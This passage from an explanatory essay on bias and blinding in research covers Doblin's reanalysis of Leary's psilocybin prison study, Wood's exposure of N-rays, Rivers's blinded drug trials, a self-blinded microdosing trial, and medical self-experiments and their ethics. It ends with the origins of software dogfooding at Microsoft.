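| Doblin's comparison at 30 months | 71% (15 of the 21 men whose files he found) | 56% |

In a group of 28, the difference between 32% and 34.3% is less than one man. The higher rate at thirty months amounts to about three more men than expected, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that psilocybin did harm. The rate for all 32 men could have been anywhere from 56% to 88%, depending on what happened to those whose files were missing.

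In their 1965 report, the researchers acknowledged that the overall return rate had not fallen. By July 1964, 16 of the 27 men released by then had gone back to prison, or 59%. But the researchers concluded that the treatment had reduced the share of men returning for new crimes from 28% to 7%. In the 1959 group, about half of those who returned had committed new crimes and the rest had violated parole. In the psilocybin group, only two men had returned for new crimes and 14 for parole violations. The researchers suggested that parole officers might have watched these men more closely than others.

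Doblin found that the claim of a large fall in crime depended on how Leary counted men's returns to prison. Leary had recorded only the first reason for each return. If police arrested a parolee for robbery, the authorities could send him back for violating parole before he was convicted of the robbery, and Leary counted him as a parole violator. Of the men whose files survived, 12 had returned by July 1964, and under Leary's rule only one of them had committed a new crime. When Doblin counted every return that led to a conviction, the number rose to seven. He was not sure that the 1959 study had used the same definitions, so he could not say how Leary's group compared with the earlier one, but the claim of a large fall in crime no longer had any support.

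Doblin's findings are more credible because he had hoped for the opposite. He began the study believing that Leary's treatment had worked. Some of the funding came from the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), an organisation he had founded that promotes psychedelic research. He also interviewed two of the former prisoners. Both were grateful for the experience and felt it had helped them, though one had gone back to prison.

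There is no evidence that psilocybin itself caused the errors, and a sober researcher who badly wanted a good result could have made all of them. In a reply printed with Doblin's article, Metzner blamed a "halo effect" that makes researchers see their data in the best light. He had helped calculate the 1959 figures and drafted most of the 1965 report, yet he admitted that in later years he sometimes talked as if the project had lowered the return rate. He could not tell whether Leary had faked the comparison or made a careless mistake, but thought carelessness was more likely. The drug may still have contributed indirectly, by giving the researchers powerful experiences that made them want the project to succeed.

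### Should psychedelic researchers take psychedelics?

*Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* (Jylkkä and Mustamo, 2025) surveyed 111 academic researchers and found that 85% had used a classic psychedelic such as LSD or psilocybin at least once. The true share may be lower, since researchers who had taken psychedelics may have been more willing to respond.

Supporters argue that nobody can fully understand an experience without having had it. A researcher who has taken psilocybin may ask better questions and recognise what a frightened volunteer is going through, much as Leary's team had argued. In the survey, 67% said their own experiences had helped their research. Among those to whom the question applied, 91% said the experiences had helped them understand the people they studied.

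Critics worry that taking psychedelics makes researchers too enthusiastic about them. A psychedelic can give people an overwhelming sense that they have learned something important, whether or not they have. Someone who has felt this may find it hard to accept a trial in which the drug does nothing. The neuroscientist Manoj Doss, quoted in the review *Psychedelics*, knew of only one researcher in the field who had never taken the drugs, and called this a conflict of interest. In the survey, 82% of researchers agreed that personal experience posed a substantial risk of biasing results.

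Jylkkä and Mustamo also found that the more researchers had used psychedelics, the more they tended to believe the drugs could improve well-being, transform society and answer spiritual questions. This doesn't prove the drugs caused these beliefs, because people who already had high hopes may have been more willing to try them. In addition, 72% said their own experiences had first drawn them to the subject.

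About half of the researchers favoured disclosure, which would let readers judge for themselves. But an earlier study found that people think less of a scientist's integrity when they learn that the scientist uses psychedelics. Only 41% felt able to be open in public about their experience.

Both sides may be right about different jobs. Having taken a drug plausibly helps a researcher design the questions or sit with the volunteers. It seems unlikely to help anyone judge whether the treated group did better, and a laboratory can give that job to someone with no stake in the result.

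### The missing prism

Expectation can mislead people even when they have taken nothing. In 1903 René Blondlot, a distinguished physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Physicists had recently found X-rays and radioactivity, so another discovery seemed plausible. N-rays were invisible, but Blondlot believed that they made a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint glow slightly brighter. According to Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, an introduction to the letter that ended the affair, at least thirty papers had confirmed N-rays within a year. Many good physicists elsewhere saw no change in brightness.

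The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*. His hosts first showed him a spark that was supposed to dim when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. Wood could see no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and tell him when his hand was in the way. They never answered correctly. They reported that the light was changing while he held his hand still, and when he moved it, the changes they described bore no relation to its movements.

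Wood's own failure to see the light change was weak evidence, because he had arrived with doubts and might have missed a faint effect he did not expect. The test with his hand was much better because it did not depend on his eyesight. If his hosts could see the rays, they should have been able to say when he blocked them.

The next experiment used an aluminium prism, which was supposed to bend the rays and spread them into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin phosphorescent line across the spectrum and noted where it brightened. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark, but the observer still reported bright and dim places in the same positions. *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, reports that Blondlot himself insisted he was seeing the same pattern. Without the prism there was nothing to produce a spectrum, so he must have been seeing what he expected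 to see. Wood had in effect planted a fault in the apparatus, and AI laboratories now use planted-fault tests for much the same purpose.

Wood also asked Blondlot and his assistant to work out from the glow which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so this result meant little by itself. But they had claimed to detect details less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, so they should have been able to tell left from right. Finally, they showed him a steel file that seemed to make a dim clock face easier to see when held near the eyes. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the clock face seemed just as easy to see.

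Blondlot's laboratory also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. The operator built up each pair of images from five-second exposures, moving the plate back and forth by hand, and he knew which image was supposed to come out brighter. Wood thought the operator might be holding the plate a fraction of a second longer on that side without realising it. The brightness of the spark also varied by about 25% from moment to moment.

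To settle the matter, Wood proposed a test with nearly all the elements of a modern blind trial. Blondlot had said N-rays passed through dry paper but not wet paper. Someone would seal wet paper inside one aluminium screen and dry paper inside another that looked identical. One person would choose the screen and keep a record, while a second took a dozen photographs without knowing which screen was in place. Sometimes the first person would leave the same screen in for two or three photographs in a row, so the photographer could not count on a change.

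His letter did not name Blondlot or Nancy, but everyone in the field knew whom he meant. Blondlot kept looking for N-rays, but Hines reports that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more paper confirming them in the following years.

### Rivers disguises his drinks

At about the time Wood was blinding other people, the English doctor and psychologist W. H. R. Rivers worked out how to blind himself. To test whether caffeine and alcohol help tired muscles, he used an ergograph, a machine on which a person repeatedly lifts a weight with one finger until the finger gives out. Many researchers had already tried this, and most had found that both drugs helped.

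Rivers began with caffeine. In his published lectures, *The Influence of Alcohol and Other Drugs on Fatigue* (Rivers, 1908), he says he soon noticed that he found the days on which he took the drug more interesting than the others, and that he felt stimulated as soon as he had swallowed it. Any excitement could increase the work done on an ergograph. People lifted more if they could see the weight rise or knew it was the last day of the experiment. Rivers realised that he could not tell whether the caffeine was helping him or whether he was just excited about taking it.

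Rivers solved this by taking a drink every day without knowing what was in it. His colleague W. E. Dixon prepared two mixtures, one containing caffeine and the other containing gentian (a bitter root) and citric acid to make it taste the same. When Rivers was the subject, Dixon sometimes gave him the bottles without telling him what they held until the experiment was over. Because Rivers was also the experimenter, this meant that neither subject nor experimenter knew which mixture he was drinking. He and his co-worker, H. N. Webber, also did a set of lifts each day before the drink to allow for good and bad days, and they kept the weight and the machine's tracings out of the subject's sight.

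Other researchers had used dummy doses before Rivers. He praised Fritz Pregl's controls in an 1896 study of testicular extract, the kind of preparation Brown-Séquard had injected into himself. He also named two others who had used dummies in drug trials. But Rivers was unusually thorough. The *International society of sports nutrition position stand* on caffeine describes his trials with Webber as double-blind, placebo-controlled and remarkably well designed.

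Caffeine still had an effect when tested against a dummy drink. In his second set of lifts, Webber did 74% as much work as in his first after caffeine, compared with 56% after the dummy. In one of Rivers's experiments, his third set was 25% better than his first on caffeine days and 22% worse on dummy days. An Italian researcher had reported in 1893 that kola, which contains caffeine, could increase the work fourfold. Rivers found a much smaller effect and thought excitement explained part of the difference. With only two subjects, he could not say what caffeine does to people in general. A larger dose seemed to make him tire sooner.

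Alcohol was harder to hide, so Dixon flavoured the dummy with capsicum, cardamom and a trace of chloroform. He also made two alcoholic drinks, one twice as strong as the other. Even if the subject recognised the stronger drink, he might still confuse the weaker one with the dummy. Using two strengths also helped show whether an effect was real, because a real effect should usually grow with the dose. In Webber's first experiment, which lasted twelve days, each drink contained 10, 5 or 0 cubic centimetres of pure alcohol. Alcohol made no difference to his work just after he drank it. An hour later, he did about as much work after the stronger drink as after the dummy, but less after the weaker one, which Rivers sensibly attributed to chance.

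The disguise failed in Webber's second experiment. He recognised the stronger drink every time and suspected the weaker one. This time he did more work on the alcohol days, especially after the stronger drink, and the improvement began as soon as he had swallowed it. The comparison with the first experiment is imperfect because he also took the drink at a different stage of the work and did sums between sets. But the doses were the same, and they seemed to help only when he could tell he was drinking alcohol.

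Rivers concluded that doses of up to 20 cubic centimetres of alcohol had no effect on muscular work, and that earlier researchers had found one because their controls were poor. At 40 cubic centimetres he saw an inconsistent increase. He also found a clue in the results of a researcher named Frey, who had ranked alcohol first as a stimulant, then sugar, coffee and pure caffeine. Coffee had a greater effect on Frey's subjects than pure caffeine, even though the caffeine dose was almost certainly larger than the amount in the coffee. Rivers pointed out that the ranking also matched how much people would enjoy taking each one.

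### Shuffling the envelopes

Rivers needed Dixon to keep the secret, but more than a century later, researchers at Imperial College London found a way for people to blind themselves at home. They were studying microdosing, which means taking a small amount of a psychedelic, usually a tenth to a fifth of a normal dose, a few times a week. Cameron (2021) notes in *Asking questions of psychedelic microdosing* that microdosing first became popular in places like Silicon Valley. Many users say it makes them happier and more creative, but they know when they have taken a dose and expect it to work.

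In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) recruited people who already planned to microdose with their own drugs. Each participant put microdoses into some opaque capsules and left identical ones empty. They sorted the capsules into eight envelopes, each holding one week's supply. Four envelopes each contained two microdoses and two empty capsules, and the other four contained only empty capsules. Every envelope also held a printed code that a phone could scan but a person could not read.

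The participants then shuffled the envelopes and used a partly random procedure to pick four, one for each week of the trial. The procedure had three equally likely outcomes: four weeks with microdoses, four weeks without, or two of each. Participants opened one envelope a week and scanned its code, so the researchers knew what was in the capsules. The participants did not find out until the end, even though they had filled every capsule themselves.

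Of the 1,630 people who signed up, 240 started and 191 finished, making this the largest placebo-controlled trial of psychedelics until then. After four weeks, those who had taken microdoses throughout reported greater well-being, mindfulness and life satisfaction, and less paranoia. Those who had taken only empty capsules also became more mindful and less paranoid, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. Without this comparison group, microdosing would have appeared to work.

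The trial left open whether microdosing has any effect. Well-being rose by 2.5 points more in the microdose group than in the placebo group, with a margin of error of 5.6 points either way, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. But the trial did show that people's reports of feeling better after a month of microdosing are poor evidence that the drug is responsible.

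Szigeti and colleagues also asked participants how they felt a few hours after taking a capsule. On microdose days, participants reported slightly better mood and more energy and creativity. They then guessed what they had taken, and their guesses mattered more than the capsules. Among people who made the same guess, those who had taken a microdose felt no better than those who had not, though they felt a stronger drug effect. Among people who had taken the same kind of capsule, those who believed it was a microdose gave significantly better reports on 21 of 22 comparisons. Some participants could not believe they had taken only empty capsules. One of them had noticed more vivid colours on some days, and accepted the result only after counting eight unused doses in the leftover envelopes.

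Participants guessed correctly 72% of the time, but that alone doesn't show that the blinding failed, because only a quarter of the capsules they had prepared contained a drug. Someone who guessed at random, saying "microdose" a quarter of the time, would be right on about 62% of days (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and someone who always said "placebo" would be right on about 75%. When participants guessed that they had taken a microdose, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guesser. They could therefore sometimes tell when they had taken one, especially when the dose was above about 12 micrograms of LSD.

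It is unclear whether people's guesses affected their moods or the reverse. Participants rated their mood before guessing what they had taken. If a microdose did cheer people up, and they guessed "microdose" because they felt cheerful, comparing only people who made the same guess would hide a real benefit. In a later survey, 86% of participants said they had already been wondering what they had taken before anyone asked, so their beliefs could have come first. Most of those who guessed correctly also seem to have relied on bodily sensations and changes in perception rather than improved mood. These findings make the placebo explanation more likely, but they don't settle the question.

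### What blinding cannot fix

Blinding works only if the subject can't tell what he has taken. A microdose is hard to notice, but the 20 or 30 milligrams of psilocybin that Leary gave his prisoners would be obvious to anyone. A trial of a strong psychedelic can include a placebo group and still fail to control for expectation, because nearly everyone will know which group they are in. *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, a 2023 reanalysis of the microdosing trial, takes its title from this distinction. Researchers can at least ask subjects what they think they took, as Szigeti and colleagues did, and report the answers.

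Even with perfect blinding, a drug that makes people overconfident will lead them to overrate their work, so researchers need an outside measurement. The microdosing trial included six computer tests of memory and reasoning, and participants did no better on them on microdose days, whatever they had taken and whatever they believed. Blinding also does not make a drug safer. Halsted would have been just as likely to become addicted if a colleague had hidden the cocaine among syringes of salt water.

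Researchers can also misinterpret the real effect of a well-disguised dose. Rivers gave up tea and coffee before his first caffeine experiment, and he felt so listless that it spoiled the work. If caffeine had then revived him, he might have concluded that it gave him extra strength, when it had only relieved his withdrawal. He went without both drinks for months before trying again. A 2026 review, *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise*, warns that the same problem still affects studies of regular coffee drinkers and recommends that researchers report how long their subjects abstained.

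Blinding does not prevent a bad choice of comparison. At Concord, a clerk who did not know which men had taken psilocybin could have counted every return to prison correctly, and Leary could still have compared one group's returns over ten months with the other's over thirty. Someone had to look up where the 56% came from to catch that mistake.

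## Medical self-experiments since 1929 and the rules made for them

The self-experimenters Werner Forssmann and Barry Marshall needed blinding less than Rivers did, because their main results did not depend on how they felt. Forssmann's evidence was an X-ray, and Marshall's came from samples of his stomach lining. Both men won Nobel Prizes. Later writers have sometimes credited Marshall with proving more than he did.

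### A tube in the heart

In 1929 Forssmann was a junior doctor at a hospital in Eberswalde, near Berlin. He wanted a quick way to get drugs into the heart in an emergency, and thought a doctor could reach it by pushing a thin tube along a vein. Many doctors feared this would kill the patient. Forssmann put a urinary catheter into a vein at his own elbow, pushed it into the right atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, and had an X-ray taken with the tube in place. His employer dismissed him for it, according to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026), a defence of small, intensive medical studies.

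One case was enough for Forssmann because a single survivor disproves the belief that nobody can survive a tube in the heart. The X-ray also let other people check where the tube was.

He learned much less about how dangerous the procedure was. Even if it killed one person in five, he would have had a four in five chance of surviving. He was also young and healthy, unlike the patients he hoped to treat. His work attracted little notice until André Cournand and Dickinson Richards refined the technique, as Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists* recounts. They used it on patients in New York in the 1940s to study how the heart and lungs work, and the three men shared the Nobel Prize in 1956.

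### What Marshall's drink proved

By 1984 Marshall and the pathologist Robin Warren, working in Perth, Australia, had found *Helicobacter pylori* in many patients with gastritis and ulcers. The bacterium might have caused these conditions, or it might have been growing in stomachs that something else had damaged. To find out which came first, Marshall needed to put the bacterium into a healthy stomach. He tried to infect piglets and failed, so he decided to drink it himself.

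Marshall first had a gastroscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach through a flexible tube and can take samples of its lining. The journal Hektoen International reports that he did not tell his boss about the plan, in case his boss forbade it. The samples were normal. He then swallowed the bacteria and was mildly ill for two weeks. Marshall and three colleagues published the results in 1985 as *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (the bacterium's name at the time). Samples from the tenth day showed gastritis, which had largely cleared up by the fourteenth.

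Marshall's result was clearer than Pettenkofer's mild diarrhoea, and he had a measurement from before the drink. He had no control group, but a healthy stomach was unlikely to become inflamed by chance within ten days of the drink. If he had stayed well, the result would have been as inconclusive as Pettenkofer's.

Marshall's illness therefore gave good evidence that the bacterium can cause acute gastritis. It did not show that the infection lasts, which it would have to do to cause long-term stomach disease. *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) reports that Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, repeated the experiment on himself and stayed infected for three years.

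Neither experiment showed that the bacterium causes ulcers. Marshall never developed an ulcer, and most infected people never do. The medical magazine Proto (2017) nevertheless credits his drink with "proving his theory that this bacterium caused ulcers", and Unwin and colleagues make a similar claim. Marshall's own paper proposed only that the infection might become chronic and make ulcers more likely. *Self-Experiment Rebooted. Historical and Ethical notes* (2026) warns that a mythologised history of "heroic" self-experiments can distort the debate about the practice.

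To connect the bacterium to ulcers, researchers had to see what happened when they removed it from patients. In 1988 Marshall and colleagues published a double-blind trial of 100 patients who had the infection and an ulcer of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. The patients took either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, along with an antibiotic or a placebo. Among patients whose infection cleared, 92% of ulcers healed, and 21% of those came back within a year. Among the others, 61% healed, and 84% of those came back. But the researchers did not randomly choose whose infection cleared, and bismuth may help ulcers heal in other ways.

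Hentschel and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 1993 trial in Austria. All 104 patients took the same acid-reducing drug and were randomly assigned to take either two antibiotics or placebos with it. Over the next year, ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. This was strong evidence that the infection kept ulcers coming back, though some people get ulcers from other causes, such as aspirin. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection.

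### Starving to check a blood test

Paul Golding, an independent researcher in Queensland, Australia, used his body to find faults in medical instruments. In 2009, while running another experiment on himself, he had three commercial laboratories measure his folate on the same mornings. Folate is a vitamin needed to make red blood cells, and a shortage early in pregnancy can cause serious defects in the baby's brain and spine. One laboratory sometimes reported three times as much folate as another. Each used a different type of machine, and together these types made up 61% of the machines used for folate tests in Australia.

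Golding could not tell from the disagreement alone which machine was wrong. He needed blood he knew was low in folate, so in May 2011, aged 58, he stopped eating foods high in it. For the last ten months he lived mainly on white rice, boiled and washed three times, with sugar and sports drinks for energy. He sent blood to all three laboratories for 586 days, at first weekly and later twice a week. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* (Golding, 2014) describes the laboratories' results.

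His haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood, began to fall after about day 469. On day 574 he gave blood for a more reliable test at the University of Florida, which found 99 nanomoles of folate per litre in his red cells, when the usual lower limit of normal is 360. The staff there had never analysed samples with so little folate. A bone marrow sample the next day confirmed the type of anaemia that folate deficiency causes.

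| Machine | Lowest reading (nanomoles per litre) | Below the usual limit of 360? | Below the laboratory's own limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0 | Yes, after day 413 | Yes, after day 357 |
| Beckman | 535 | Never | Yes, after day 308 |
| Roche | 879 | Never | Once, slightly, before the laboratory raised its limit |

A doctor relying on the Roche machine could have missed the deficiency in a patient who was already anaemic. The Beckman machine also read far too high, but its laboratory flagged the deficiency because it used a higher limit. The readings from these two machines had a correlation of 0.91, and each matched the Siemens readings less closely. Because their errors were correlated, anyone who trusted the majority would have accepted the two readings furthest from the Florida result. It took an outside measurement to expose the error.

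Golding designed the study, served as its subject and analysed the data, but other people measured his blood and examined his bone marrow, so his feelings about the machines could not change their readings. The study's main weakness is that it had only one subject and used only one laboratory for each machine. Something unusual in his blood could have interfered with a test, although he thought differences in how the laboratories prepared the samples were a more likely explanation. He also could not explain why the Siemens readings stayed flat for the first 343 days while those from the other two machines fell.

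A second result shows how hard it is to generalise from one person. In the early 1960s the American doctor Victor Herbert ate a low-folate diet and became anaemic in about four months, and textbooks still give that as the time the body's stores last. In a companion paper, Golding (2014) reported that his own anaemia took more than fifteen months to appear. Herbert's diet also left him short of iron and potassium, which confused his results, so Golding took supplements. But Golding also began with plenty of folate in his blood, so each result may be correct for the man it came from.

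### Counting the successes

The most widely quoted figures on self-experiments come from the cardiologist Allen Weisse's *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research* (2012). Weisse reviewed 465 documented cases from the previous two centuries and found eight deaths, or fewer than 2%. He judged about nine in ten of the experiments successful.

A self-experiment could count as a success even if its conclusion was wrong. Proto describes the successes as experiments that yielded valuable data or supported a hypothesis. *These Five Doctors Experimented on Themselves* (Futterman, 2021) describes them as results that supported the experimenter's own hypothesis. By the second standard, Brown-Séquard's injections and Pettenkofer's drink were both successes, although both men were wrong.

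Failures are also less likely to be counted. A self-experiment usually has to appear in a paper, a memoir or a history book to be documented, and a researcher who learns nothing has little to write about. *Testing The Most Curious Subject*, in The Scientist, also points out that a failure may endanger a researcher's reputation and funding. Suppose that 1,000 researchers experiment on themselves and half of them succeed. If nine in ten of the successes are published but only one in ten of the failures is, a historian will find 450 successes and 50 failures, a success rate of 90%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so Weisse's figure is weak evidence of how often self-experiments succeed.

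The count also depends on how self-experimentation is defined. Arsen Fiks compiled a long list of self-experimenters that other historians have used. According to Aronson (2021), in *When I Use a Word . . . Self-experimentation*, Fiks counted only experiments "fully prepared in advance". Such a rule excludes chemists who taste new compounds on impulse and X-ray pioneers who burn their hands over years of routine work.

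The number of deaths is just as uncertain. Brabin and Brabin looked only at doctors and other medical researchers who exposed themselves to infections. They found about 180 cases since 1767, and the deaths they mention add up to 11, or about 6%. All 11 fall within the two centuries that Weisse covered, yet he found only eight deaths across all fields of medicine. Some of the 11 are doubtful, including those of Lazear, who denied having experimented on himself, and Clara Maass, a nurse who volunteered for other people's yellow fever research. Other deaths may be missing, because there was no register of them and Brabin and Brabin think that many self-infections went unreported. There is little record of the Texas doctor who died while testing cocaine beyond a short notice in a medical journal.

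Self-experiments also harmed researchers who survived them. Halsted's cocaine experiments left him addicted, and Carroll died in 1907 of heart damage that his yellow fever may have caused.

Other people can be harmed even when a self-experimenter stays well. In 1835 the French doctor Antoine Clot put pus from a plague patient into cuts in his skin and did not fall ill. He became an influential opponent of the theory that plague is contagious, and England and Australia abolished their plague quarantines in 1841. In the 1930s the American researchers John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each took his own polio vaccine without harm, but both vaccines later gave some children polio. If a vaccine paralyses one child in a thousand, a researcher who tests it on himself will almost certainly notice nothing, and most adults at the time were probably already immune to polio.

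### Should researchers go first?

Researchers have long felt that they should not ask volunteers to take a risk they would refuse themselves. The nutrition scientist Elsie Widdowson defended this principle in 1958. A form of it also appears in the Nuremberg Code, ten rules for human experiments that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors. Under article 5, researchers may not run an experiment if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

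The legal scholar George Annas, whose analysis Pugh and colleagues summarise, thinks the exception had more to do with the trial than with ethics. American prosecutors needed a case against the Nazi doctors that nobody could turn against the United States, whose army had knowingly risked lives in the yellow fever experiments. Annas rejects the exception because an experiment that is likely to kill its volunteers is just as likely to kill them when the researcher joins in.

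In his 1969 essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that researchers should be the first to volunteer for experiments. He worried that an experiment turns a person into a thing that others use, and he did not think a signed consent form was enough to put this right. In his view, a subject should also share the purpose of the research, understand it and be free to refuse, and researchers meet these conditions best. He knew there were too few scientists to fill every study, so he wanted the next volunteers to be other people who are well placed to understand the research and choose freely. The poor, the sick and prisoners should come last, although they are often the easiest to recruit.

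Jonas's argument concerns who may fairly bear a risk. It does not make a scientist's body a good test of whether something is safe for everyone else, as the polio vaccines showed. The argument is also weaker when researchers are less free than he assumed. In the 1940s a Danish drug company called Medicinalco encouraged its scientists to test new drugs on themselves. Hurley, writing in a medical history journal, reports that the scientists were known as the "Death Battalion". Anyone who gave a blood sample got a glass of port, and each year the most prolific self-experimenter won a plastic skeleton. The practice led to a useful discovery when the research director, who had been taking disulfiram, felt ill after his lunchtime beer. Doctors now prescribe the drug to help people stop drinking. But an employee who didn't want to take part may have found it hard to say so.

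Staff may also feel pressure when their boss is the subject. The Boston kidney specialist Sushrut Waikar planned to be the first volunteer in his own study, to find any problems with the procedure. His team would have had to inject him with a harmless dye and take his blood and urine over several hours. He withdrew after surveying the team and finding that some doubted he needed to take part and others were squeamish about performing procedures on a colleague.

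Another objection is that researchers who badly want an answer may misjudge the risk. In 2014 the neurologist Philip Kennedy, then 67, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his healthy brain. American regulators had withdrawn permission for him to use the implants in patients. His brain swelled, and he woke up unable to speak or move. He recovered, went back four months later for a second operation, and eventually had the device removed because the wound would not heal. Proto reports that Kennedy considered the results well worth the risk, but other researchers had trouble checking his data because nobody else was using his electrodes.

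Pugh and colleagues doubt that ambition or desperation makes a person unable to choose freely. People often make sensible decisions when they have much to gain or few options left. *Review of Scientific Self-Experimentation* (2019), by Hanley, Bains and Church, goes further and argues that there are no ethical barriers to the practice, because a true self-experimenter puts nobody else at risk of unethical treatment. This argument is persuasive for someone like Golding, who worked alone, but less persuasive for Kennedy, who needed a surgeon to operate on him, or for Marshall, who could have passed on his infection.

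Ethics committees do not agree about self-experiments either. In the United States, a 1974 law required their approval for federally funded research on people, but it did not mention researchers who study themselves. Some committees refuse all such proposals, while others decide case by case. When the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack asked to scan his own brain twice a week, his university's committee decided the project was not research on human subjects, and he continued the scans for 18 months. Experts also disagree about how the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research, applies to self-experiments. Golding argued that it did not apply to him because it covers research that doctors do on other people, while Brabin and Brabin think it requires self-experimenters to get a committee's approval.

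### A home-made vaccine and a home-grown virus

In 2020 the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), a group of scientists and other volunteers, designed a COVID-19 vaccine that people could make themselves and spray into their noses. They published the recipe and took the vaccine before any trial had shown that it worked. One of them was the geneticist George Church, who had co-written the 2019 review.

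By staying well, the volunteers would have learned almost nothing about whether their vaccine worked. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine that year, fewer than one in a hundred people who got a placebo caught COVID-19 during the months of follow-up. At that rate, there is more than a four in five chance that twenty people who took a useless vaccine would all stay well. The volunteers could have their blood tested for antibodies, but they would still need a large trial to learn whether any antibodies protected them. Critics worried that people who wrongly believed the volunteers' vaccine had made them immune might take fewer precautions and infect others.

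Beata Halassy, a virologist in Croatia, had a more urgent reason to experiment on herself. Doctors had removed her breast in 2016 and given her chemotherapy, but the cancer returned, and by 2020 a tumour had grown into her chest muscle. Some viruses infect and destroy tumour cells more readily than healthy ones, and researchers were already testing them as cancer treatments, often with disappointing results. Halassy was not a specialist in these treatments, but she knew how to grow viruses. She prepared two in her laboratory and had them injected into the tumour, first a measles strain used in vaccines and then a virus that causes flu-like symptoms at worst. Her cancer doctors monitored her and were ready to start standard treatment.

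The tumour shrank greatly within two months and came away from the muscle, and surgeons then removed it. She had further treatment and had been free of cancer for 45 months when she and her colleagues published the case in 2024. Tumours like hers rarely shrink without treatment, and doctors could measure the change, so this is fairly good evidence that the injections shrank the tumour, though it doesn't show which virus contributed more. The long remission is weaker evidence because surgery and the later treatment may have caused it. The case also doesn't show how often the method would work, since a patient who tried it and died would probably not have published a paper.

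### Doing it and publishing it

Halassy had trouble finding a journal to publish her case. Some editors may have feared that other patients would copy her before trying standard treatment. Her institution's ethics committee had said that a self-experiment needed no review, so the editors also had no ethics review to rely on.

Pugh and colleagues respond to this problem by separating the question of whether a person may experiment on herself from the question of whether a journal should publish the result. They think a free society should usually allow the experiment if she works privately and endangers nobody else, even when the risk is foolish. Publication presents the experiment as research, which other people may act on, so they argue that a published experiment should meet the ethical standards of research even if nobody approved it beforehand.

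They want editors to ask whether the experimenter understood what she was doing, whether the risk was reasonable and whether she endangered others. To judge the risk, editors should consider what was known before the experiment, whether she could have made it safer or studied the danger first, and whether the likely benefit was worth it. Halassy meets most of these criteria. She was an expert with a life-threatening illness and few good options, and both viruses had a record of safety in people. But she used viruses made to laboratory standards instead of the stricter standards for medicines, and her paper did not explain why. The viruses were also live, so she might have passed them to people near her, though careful handling would have made this unlikely.

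Pugh and colleagues leave open what to do when an experiment fails these tests but produces a very valuable result. They imagine a researcher making an important discovery by taking a terrible risk during a psychotic episode. Some ethicists would never publish it, while others would because suppressing the discovery would harm the patients it could help and would not undo the risk.

The proposal would help editors judge the reports they receive, but it would not add the failures missing from Weisse's count. Editors would judge the risk by what was known beforehand, so an experiment that ended badly could still qualify, but only if someone wrote it up. Pugh and colleagues also encourage self-experimenters who expect to publish to seek a committee's approval in advance, as long as the review is quick enough not to delay treatment. A committee that reviewed the plan would have a record of it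 even if the experiment failed and its author never reported it.

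## Dogfooding: software makers as their own users

Programmers who test unfinished software on themselves usually risk losing a file rather than their health, and they don't need approval from an ethics committee. Dogfooding means that the people who can fix a fault also experience it. But they work for the company that made the product, and they may use it differently from its customers.

### Where the name came from

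Nobody knows for certain who first compared software to dog food. In *Eating Your Own Dog Food*, an essay in *IEEE Software*, Harrison (2006) traced the phrase to 1980s television advertisements about the actor Lorne Greene feeding Alpo to his own dogs. Other accounts date the advertisements to the 1970s. Harrison had also heard that the president of Kal Kan, another pet-food company, ate a can of its dog food at each annual shareholders' meeting. Contributors to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange have suggested other origins without evidence, including an older business phrase, "eating our own cooking".

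The earliest known use of the phrase in software dates from 1988. According to Cook (2013), the Microsoft manager Paul Maritz sent an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" to Brian Valentine, the test manager for a networking product, challenging him to get more people inside the company to use the product. Maritz may not have coined the phrase. In *Eating Your Own Dogfood*, Jon Hall, writing as maddog, says he began using it "many years ago" at Digital Equipment Corporation, but he gives no date.

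Greene's advertisement was meant to show that he trusted the product, not to find its faults. Companies still use dogfooding for both purposes. The analyst firm RedMonk notes that marketing for online services is full of claims that the seller's own staff rely on them.

### Building Windows NT on Windows NT

Microsoft's best-known early case is Windows NT, an operating system (the software that runs a computer and its other programs). Dave Cutler joined the company in 1988 to lead the project, which Maritz later oversaw. The programmers first worked on an older system called OS/2. Cutler recalls in *Dave Cutler Talks NT, Cairo, and More* that it was "abysmal" and they couldn't wait to switch to their own. They had switched by March 1991, according to *Programming Windows*, and the laboratory that assembled everyone's code did so that month. Microsoft was now using NT to build NT, much as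 some compilers (programs that translate code into a form a computer can run) translate their own code.

*Climbing the Peak* (Zachary, 1993), a Wall Street Journal article, described the daily routine when about 200 developers and testers were working on 4.3 million lines of code. Each morning, staff called builders combined the latest changes into a new test version of the whole system, known as a build. Cutler insisted on a daily build so that his programmers could use it that day. At night, testers ran it on 200 computers under strains that rarely occur in real life, such as reading and writing files without a pause until morning. They then investigated every machine that had crashed or stopped. On a great night, only about four machines (2%) failed.

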